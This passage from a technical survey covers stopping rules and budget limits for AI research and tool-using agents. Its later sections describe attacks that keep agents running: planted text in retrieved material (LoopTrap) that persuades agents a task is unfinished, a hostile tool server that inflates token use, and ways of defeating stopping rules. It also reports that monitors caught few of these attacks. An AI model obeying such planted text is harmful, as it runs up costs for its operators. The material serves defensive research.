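| 2WikiMultihopQA | 18.4% | 19.9% | 37% | 17% |
| MuSiQue | 8.3% | 8.6% | 20% | 2% |

The accuracy figures are for lists from the answer key, which a deployed agent would not have. When a model wrote the lists from the question alone, accuracy also held up on all three datasets, but the savings were much smaller.

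In these tests, the supporting text was always available. When Roh and Han switched to an open search of Wikipedia, the share of HotpotQA questions with an exact answer fell to 10.9%. HALT then stopped the search on 6.4% of questions instead of 67.6%, and saved only 4% of rounds. Stopping so rarely is useful for accuracy, since the agent got 39% of those questions right. But HALT therefore saves the fewest rounds when retrieval is poor and searches are most likely to be futile.

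Soudani and colleagues built a controller that does look for futile searches. Its main signal is *document novelty*, the share of retrieved documents that the agent has not seen before. It also considers how much successive queries differ, whether they are still related to the question and, on one dataset, how many of the question's conditions the agent has covered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads these signals after every search and chooses whether to let the agent continue, give it a new line of search or make it answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions, the results were:

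| Agent | Searches, alone | Searches, with controller | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 77.8 | 33.6 | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| WebWeaver | 75.0 | 50.7 | 47.8% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.3 | 36.8 | 32.0% | 34.9% |
| ReAct | 35.3 | 25.4 | 35.7% | 39.1% |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 29.6 | 21.7 | 30.5% | 29.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3 | 27.0 | 23.0% | 26.4% |
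| AgentCPM-Report | 14.4 | 18.2 | 11.7% | 12.0% |

The gains in accuracy may come as much from the new queries as from better stopping. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote those queries, and several of the agents run on much smaller models. On NeuCLIR, a set of 74 topics, five of the seven agents searched more with the controller. AgentCPM-Explore halved its searches there, but the share of relevant documents it found fell from 52.1% to 42.5%.

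Novelty is also a poor signal for the broken index. The controller's instructions require near-zero novelty over many searches before it stops the agent. Novelty drops to zero if the index returns the same lighthouse page every time, but it stays at 100% if the index returns a lighthouse, then a snail, then a football club, so the stopping condition isn't met. The relevance check doesn't help because it examines the queries, which are still about Utzon.

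### Checking whether the agent may declare success

Other systems check the agent's claim that it has finished. Jason Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls his version *Evidence-Carrying Termination* (ECT). It works as follows:

1. Before the run, a trusted contract lists the values that the answer must contain, the people and dates they must concern and the calculations the agent may use.
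2. During the run, the harness keeps a receipt for every tool call.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that links each value to its receipts and to a calculation.
4. An ordinary program checks the receipts and repeats the calculation. If everything matches, the run is complete. Otherwise the agent has to continue.

Liu first tested ECT on 288 frozen situations in which the agent should not yet finish. He made them by introducing eight kinds of fault into 36 tasks, such as a missing value, a receipt for the wrong person or a number altered after retrieval. ECT did not let the agent finish in any of them. A critic taken from existing agent software let the agent finish in 252 and declared it stuck in the other 36, although it could still have recovered. Both allowed all 36 correct answers.

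Liu designed the faults to break rules that ECT enforces, which makes the result of 0 out of 288 less surprising. A test with live agents included three kinds of fault that were not in the original set. In 18 runs with these faults, ECT allowed no premature finishes, while the existing controller allowed 6. In the 66 runs in the main analysis that started from incomplete work, ECT allowed none and the controller allowed 40. The agents reached a supported answer about equally often, in 97 of 132 runs with ECT and 92 with the controller. ECT used about 0.9 more decisions and 4,650 more tokens per run.

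ECT checks that an answer matches the recorded evidence, not that the evidence is true. If a corrupted page gives 1998 as the year of Utzon's prize, an agent that copies that date can still pass.

When no evidence exists, such a gate makes runs longer. If an agent with the broken index has a 5% chance of trying to finish at each step, it stops after 20 steps on average without the gate. With the gate, it never stops because it never has a valid receipt. The live test couldn't reveal this problem because the agents had at most four decisions per run and could always recover the missing evidence.

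The system therefore needs a separate way to end in failure. ECT allows a "stuck" outcome, but a rejected certificate doesn't prove that no recovery is available, so a different rule has to establish that. *Harness-Search* (2026) describes a similar gate whose only two outcomes are "answer ready" and "search more", so only a limit elsewhere in the system can end a fruitless search. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) lets the system conclude that it cannot answer, but only after it reaches its maximum number of iterations. In the coding-agent tests in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), an agent can hand the problem to a human at any point, which ends the run without claiming success.

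### False stops and wasted calls

A more sensitive detector wastes fewer calls on stalled searches but stops more searches that would have succeeded. This trade-off can be steep when the progress measure is noisy, as in the T3 example. Suppose measured progress averages 0.3 per step in a productive search and zero in a stalled one, with noise of 0.5, and that any reading of zero or less counts as no progress. The detector would then record no progress on 27% of productive steps and 50% of stalled ones.

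| Useless readings in a row before stopping | Average steps to a false stop in a productive search | Average steps to detect a stall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65 | 14 |
| 6 | 3,200 | 126 |
| 17 | 5 billion | 262,142 |

The window of 17 that satisfies the bound on false stops is nearly useless for detecting stalls. A window of three detects them quickly but cuts off about a quarter of productive searches that need 20 steps. A less noisy measure of progress allows fast detection with few false stops. If the noise falls to 0.1 and any reading of 0.15 or less counts as no progress, a window of three detects a stall in 3.5 steps on average and makes a false stop about once in 3,600 steps.

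Soudani and colleagues describe both kinds of error in their own controller. In one run, the agent had found the right film, *Lipstick*, and was making a final check when the controller told it to answer. The answer didn't name the film, so it counted as wrong. In the search for Gregory Hoblit's university, the controller kept suggesting new directions instead of stopping. The agent reached the right answer after 63 iterations, compared with 32 without the controller.

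A test that measures only one kind of error can give a useless rule a high score. For example, Liu notes that a rule that always continues never accepts an unsupported answer. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists benchmarks that measure the opposite failure, continuing when the agent should stop. One of them, FeasiGen, removes a tool that the task requires and records how often the agent continues anyway.

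### When a detector can replace a cap

A detector guarantees a bound only if it must fire on every possible run. Semantic early stopping fires only if the drafts settle, and it is a conjecture that they will. HALT and ECT end a run only when the agent has found enough evidence. The controller for research agents leaves the decision to stop to a language model.

Some detectors are certain to fire. If an agent can make only five different calls, a rule that stops it when it repeats any earlier call ends the run by the sixth. If a search tool covers 100,000 documents, a rule that stops after five searches in a row without a new document ends the run within 500,005 searches. The rule that compares each question with all earlier ones must also fire eventually, because only finitely many embeddings can all differ from one another by at least a fixed amount. But for embeddings of 384 numbers and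 a similarity limit of 0.9, a standard volume argument guarantees only that it fires within about $10^{284}$ questions. If the rule compares each question only with the previous one, an agent that alternates between two dissimilar questions can run forever.

A harness can avoid relying on these bounds by ending the run when a detector fires or the run reaches a step cap. With a cap of 100 steps and the three-reading window in the table, a stalled run takes about 14 steps on average and never more than 100.

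## Environments that try to keep the agent running

The broken index in the Sydney Opera House example returns paragraphs about lighthouses to every agent, whatever its stopping rule. An attacker who controls the index and knows the agent's stopping rule could pick each result to make the run longer. The attacker may want to run up the owner's bill, which security researchers call a *denial-of-wallet* attack, or to tie up computers that other users need.

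### Which stopping rules survive

A step cap still guarantees termination when an attacker controls what the tools return. If the harness ends every run after 20 calls and no tool can change the count, the attacker gets at most 20 calls. A random stopping rule also works if the harness makes the random draw. The model's own probability of stopping gives no such guarantee, because it depends on context that the attacker partly writes.

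An attacker can defeat a rule that ends a search after five useless results in a row by repeatedly returning four irrelevant paragraphs and then one that looks useful, such as a true statement that Jørn Utzon was born in Copenhagen. Each apparently useful result resets the count to zero before it reaches five. After 1,000 calls, the agent has 200 such results and the rule has not fired. Raising the limit to ten makes the attack easier, because the attacker then needs only one such result in every ten.

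| Stopping rule | Calls in a hostile environment | What keeps the run going |
|---|---|---|
| Harness stops after 20 calls | At most 20 | Nothing |
| Harness stops with a 5% chance after each call | 20 on average | Nothing |
| Five useless results in a row | No limit | One useful-looking result in every five |
| 95% confidence in "yes" or "no" | No limit | Favourable and unfavourable results in turn |
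| Another call costs more than its expected benefit | No limit | One promising lead in every seven results |
| Five searches in a row without a new document | No limit | One new page in every five searches |

The fifth row refers to the agent that gave up after nine useless results, when its odds that the source worked had fallen from 4 to below 0.2. Suppose it also thinks a working source is ten times as likely as a broken one to return a promising lead. Six useless results multiply the odds by about 0.12 and a lead then multiplies them by 10, so each round of seven calls raises the odds by about 18%.

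An agent does better if it allows for attackers in advance. If it assigns this particular trick a probability of 1%, the earlier bound for an agent penalized for each call still applies, and the trick can keep it running for at most 2,000 calls on average. The bound sets no limit when the agent assigns the trick zero probability.

In the previous section, the rule about new documents limited how long the agent could run only because the search tool covered a fixed collection. A website can generate a new page for every request, so an agent following the same rule there might never stop.

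Limiting the number of resets fixes the rule of five. Suppose only the first three useful-looking results reset the count, and every later result counts as useless. Each reset comes after at most five calls, and five more calls end the run, so the run lasts at most $3 \times 5 + 5 = 20$ calls. This bound holds however the agent judges the results. By the compactness argument, an attacker could keep a deterministic agent running forever if there were no bound on its number of calls.

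Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who sends only ordinary inputs, such as documents, web addresses and support tickets. These can be enough to keep a loop running when no cap covers it, so the attacker doesn't need to break into anything.

The harness also has to protect its counter from bugs in its own code. *Concordat* (2026) describes an agent-building library that splits an agent's budget whenever that agent hands work to another. Version 0.0.3 let an agent increase its own budget by allocating a negative amount to a sub-agent. The next version fixed this.

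### A slow source looks like a dead one

Suppose a slow but working source returns "no result yet" to the first $m$ calls and the answer to the next one, while a dead source returns "no result yet" to every call. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent makes call $m+1$ to the slow source and so gets the answer.

Through call $m$, the two sources return exactly the same results. The agent's choices depend only on what it has seen and on its own random draws, so it makes call $m+1$ to the dead source with the same probability $p$. The average number of calls it wastes there is therefore at least

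$$E[T_{\text{dead}}] \ge p\,(m+1).$$

An agent that always waits for the slow source has $p = 1$, so it wastes $m + 1$ calls on the dead source. An agent with a 90% chance of getting an answer that arrives on call 100 wastes an average of at least 90 calls on the dead source.

Better judgement cannot get the agent around this bound, because a slow honest source and a dead one return identical results until the slow one answers. An agent that waits for every honest source, however slow, never stops calling a dead one, while an agent with a cap of $N$ calls abandons every honest source that takes longer than $N$. In the experiments with failing sources, an agent using the rule of five abandoned a source that recovered after exactly five failures.

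Information from elsewhere, such as a status page that someone else maintains, can help. A test query with a known answer, which worked well against a broken source in the section on costs, is much weaker here because an attacker can answer it correctly and withhold everything else.

### How long to wait before falling back

The agent often has a more expensive way to get the answer, such as asking a human expert. Suppose each call to the source costs 1 and the fallback costs 10. If the agent knew that the source would return the answer on call $D$, it would keep calling when $D$ is below 10 and use the fallback immediately when $D$ is above 10, so the best cost in hindsight is $\min(D, 10)$.

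This is the *ski-rental problem*, in which a skier doesn't know how long the season will last and must decide each day whether to rent skis for 1 or buy them for 10. The standard measure of a rule is its *competitive ratio*, the largest possible ratio of its cost to the best cost in hindsight. If the agent makes a fixed number of calls and then falls back, the worst case is a source that would have answered the very next call:

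| Calls before the fallback | Cost in the worst case | Best cost in hindsight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 19 | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 99 | 109 | 10 | 10.9 |

The best fixed limit is nine calls. If the source answers within that limit, the agent makes no more calls than necessary. Otherwise it uses the equivalent of 19 calls, when going straight to the fallback would have used 10. For a fallback equivalent to $B$ calls, the best fixed limit is $B-1$ calls, which gives a worst-case ratio of $2 - 1/B$ to the least the agent could have used.

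The agent can lower the ratio by choosing at random when to fall back. With a fair coin toss between seven calls and nine, its average cost against a dead source is 18, which gives a ratio of 1.8. To find the best distribution, let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent uses the fallback in place of its $i$-th call. Compare a source that answers on call $j$ with one that answers a call earlier. The delay costs the agent 10 more if it had planned to fall back at exactly that point, 1 more if it had planned to fall back later, and nothing more if it has already left. The average increase is

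$$10\,p_j + p_{j+1} + \cdots + p_{10}.$$

The best cost in hindsight rises by 1 with each such delay, up to the tenth call. If the increase is the same number $c$ every time, the ratio is $c$ whenever the source answers. Setting neighbouring increases equal gives $p_j = 0.9\,p_{j+1}$, and the last one gives $c = 10\,p_{10}$. The probabilities must add up to one, so

$$c = \frac{1}{1-0.9^{10}} \approx 1.54.$$

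The agent goes straight to the fallback 5.9% of the time and makes all nine calls 15.4% of the time. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Algorithms via Input Subsampling* (2026) calls the optimal rule an *equalizer*, because an attacker gains nothing by choosing one time over another. *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018) gives the distribution for any price $B$. As $B$ grows, the randomised rule's ratio rises towards $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$ and the fixed rule's ratio rises towards 2. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (Cardas, Perotin and Simon, 2026) restates the standard result that these limits are the best possible for randomised and fixed rules respectively.

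The randomised guarantee holds only if the attacker chooses $D$ without seeing the draw. If the attacker learns from a leaked log that the agent will leave after four calls, it can make the source answer on the fifth, and the ratio is 2.8 again.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If the draw sends the agent straight to the fallback when the source would have answered the first call, the agent uses ten times the resources it needed. For large $B$, *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) gives a worst-case probability of $(\sqrt e - 1)/(e-1)$, or about 38%, that the agent uses more than twice the minimum, which never happens under the best fixed rule.

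Extra information can improve the ratio, but only if the source doesn't manipulate it. Cardas and colleagues study a source that sends one signal at a random moment before it finishes, with every moment equally likely. The best ratios then fall to about 1.48 for a fixed rule and 1.44 for a randomised one. A hostile source could instead choose when to send the signal.

The model leaves out several features of real agents:

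- The fallback always works and has a known price. If the only alternative is to give up, $B$ has to stand for the value of the lost answer.
- Every call costs the same. In practice, calls become more expensive as the history grows, and the attacker controls how long the results are. The harness should therefore compare the money spent so far with the price of the fallback, instead of counting calls.
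- The answer is correct when it comes. A misleading document ends the run early and cheaply, with the wrong answer.
- There is only one task. An agent that wastes nine calls on each of 1,000 tasks has wasted 9,000 calls, although its ratio is 1.9 every time.

### Attacks on the decision to stop

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether text in the material an agent reads can lead the agent to conclude that its task is unfinished. The attacker has to prepare the text in advance and can't see the run. The study's eight agents are different language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same ReAct-style harness with simulated tools. Each worked on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools.

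Fixed texts meant to keep the agent running multiplied its number of steps by 2.33 on average. LoopTrap, an automated system that adapts the text to the model and the task, raised the average multiplier to 3.57, with a peak of 25. Token use rose by a factor of 3.93. In one published run, GPT-4o took 24 steps instead of 6 to find the two countries in an Asian group whose capitals are furthest apart, and it still gave the expected answer.

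LoopTrap at least doubled the number of steps for 86.3% of model-task pairs. A pair counts as a success if any attempt works, and the system had up to 60 attempts at each, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some successes. Comparisons between models also deserve caution, because the paper names Gemini-3-Pro as the most resistant to the fixed texts in one place and GLM-5 in another. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested and may respond differently.

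Tasks with checkable answers were harder to prolong. One kind of text multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics. This fits the earlier finding that agents rarely turn their judgements into a decision to stop. Text that only claims that work remains has less influence when the agent can check the answer itself.

Xu and colleagues tested no defences. They suggest an independent check on progress and a stricter separation between trusted instructions and retrieved text.

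### Making a successful task expensive

An attacker can also let the agent succeed but make the task expensive by prolonging it. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who runs a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The hostile server returned the same correct result as an honest one, but only after a long exchange. The tests covered six models and two tool-use benchmarks, with 464 queries in total.

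The models wrote an average of 87 to 1,298 tokens per query with the honest server and 57,000 to 90,000 with the hostile one. The increase ranged from 66-fold to 658-fold and was largest for the model and benchmark with the shortest normal output. With the hostile server, the models both produced the long exchange and completed the task in 76% to 96% of cases, while they completed it in 84% to 100% of cases with the honest server. Other work on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed.

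The researchers tried three kinds of defence:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| A filter for text that a language model finds improbable | The attack stayed within the range of normal tool descriptions |
| Monitors that judge the agent's output or the whole run | They flagged fewer than 3% of attacks |
| Caps on tokens or tool calls per session | They limited the cost, but the attack used up most of the allowance |

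The monitors failed, two of them because they were trained to recognise unsafe content, which a long but ordinary exchange with a tool does not contain. Zhou and colleagues used a simulated agent and tasks that needed only one tool, so the multiples may not hold for deployed systems.

### Limits that the attacker cannot reset

A harness can address the failures of simple caps by limiting several quantities at once. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tool results that stay in the conversation history. In one run, a tool added about 400 unnecessary tokens to a single result, and each of the next three model calls became about 400 tokens longer.

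Of 69 attack sessions with known prices, 51 cost more than \$0.10 and the most expensive cost \$3.40. No harmless session cost more than \$0.025. Four limits were then added to the harness, on prompt size, prompt growth between calls, the number of tool calls and total cost. When 41 recorded attacks were replayed, the limits stopped all of them under strict, moderate and relaxed settings.

A recorded attack can't adapt, so the researchers also constructed seven sequences, most of them designed to avoid particular limits. The most expensive reached \$0.105, just above the \$0.10 cost limit, before a limit stopped it. The limits stopped 23 of 25 live attacks, and a separate restriction on message size had already blocked the other two.

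In another test, the moderate limit on consecutive tool calls also interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. Applying that limit only when the history was growing suspiciously prevented these interruptions, but the cost limit still stopped seven of the 60.

Another version released more money only after the harness had independently verified a milestone. Statements by the model or a tool didn't count as verification, so an attacker couldn't get more budget with results that merely looked useful. The agent completed 22 of 24 tasks with a budget that could rise from \$0.10 to \$0.16, compared with 13 under a fixed \$0.10, but the larger budget alone might explain the difference.

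*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu et al., 2026) applies the same idea to the whole run. Its harness divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each a one-time token budget. Retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't renew its budget. Recovery from failures draws on a separate pool that all subtasks share. Nothing refills this pool, so an attacker can't get more calls by causing more failures.

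Before each model call, the harness reserves enough tokens for the full request and the longest permitted reply. If too few tokens remain in the budget, it blocks the call. This prevents the overruns that occur when a harness counts tokens only after each call. Total use stays within the budget as long as the model provider enforces the reply limit and reports usage correctly.

The main tests used Qwen3.8-Flash on simulated customer-service tasks, with and without these controls. Without an attack, both versions used about 180,000 tokens per task and completed 76% of tasks. Under the strongest version of each attack, the results were:

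| Attack | Tokens without controls | Tokens with controls | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool results | 913,000 | 211,000 | −3 points |
| Unnecessary text that stays in the history | 275,000 | 213,000 | −14 points |
| False error messages | 218,000 | 207,000 | +5 points |

The saving was only 5% for false errors, the attack closest to a tool that returns nothing useful. But each task contained at most four such errors, which raised token use by only about a fifth, so there was little to save. The test doesn't show how the controls would perform against a source that kept failing indefinitely.

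Across all strengths of the false-error attack, the agent completed 55% of tasks with the recovery pool and 31% without it. But the harness confirms progress by checking business records such as orders. A research agent looking for the year of Utzon's prize has no such record, so its harness can't easily distinguish a real lead from a fake one.

### Why staying under the cap still pays

Suppose a service runs 10,000 tasks a day. Tasks normally average 5 calls, but a few need many more, so the operator caps each task at 100 calls. An attacker who stretches every task to 99 calls never triggers the cap. The agents still return correct answers and report no errors, but they make 990,000 calls a day instead of 50,000. At one cent per call, the daily bill rises from \$500 to \$9,900.

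Lowering the per-task cap would cut off long, legitimate tasks. A daily limit on all tasks together lets any one task run long, and it works because the total is much more predictable than any single task. If the number of calls per task has a standard deviation of 10 and tasks are independent, the total for 10,000 tasks has a standard deviation of $10 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1{,}000$. A daily limit of 55,000 calls is then five standard deviations above normal use, and an attack costs the operator at most about \$50 more than a normal day.

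Real demand varies more than this, so the limit would need a larger margin. It would also have to cover retries and sub-agents, and every task would have to draw on the same counter. Zhang, Xia and colleagues limit one run at a time, as do Chen, Lyu and colleagues, so neither group's experiments test a shared limit.

A shared daily limit also gives attackers a new target, because one who uses it up by noon stops the service for everyone until midnight. The operator can reduce this risk by giving each tool server its own daily limit across all tasks. If that limit is 100 unanswered calls, a server can waste only that many before every later task that day goes straight to the fallback. With a limit of nine calls per task instead, it could waste 90,000 calls over 10,000 tasks.
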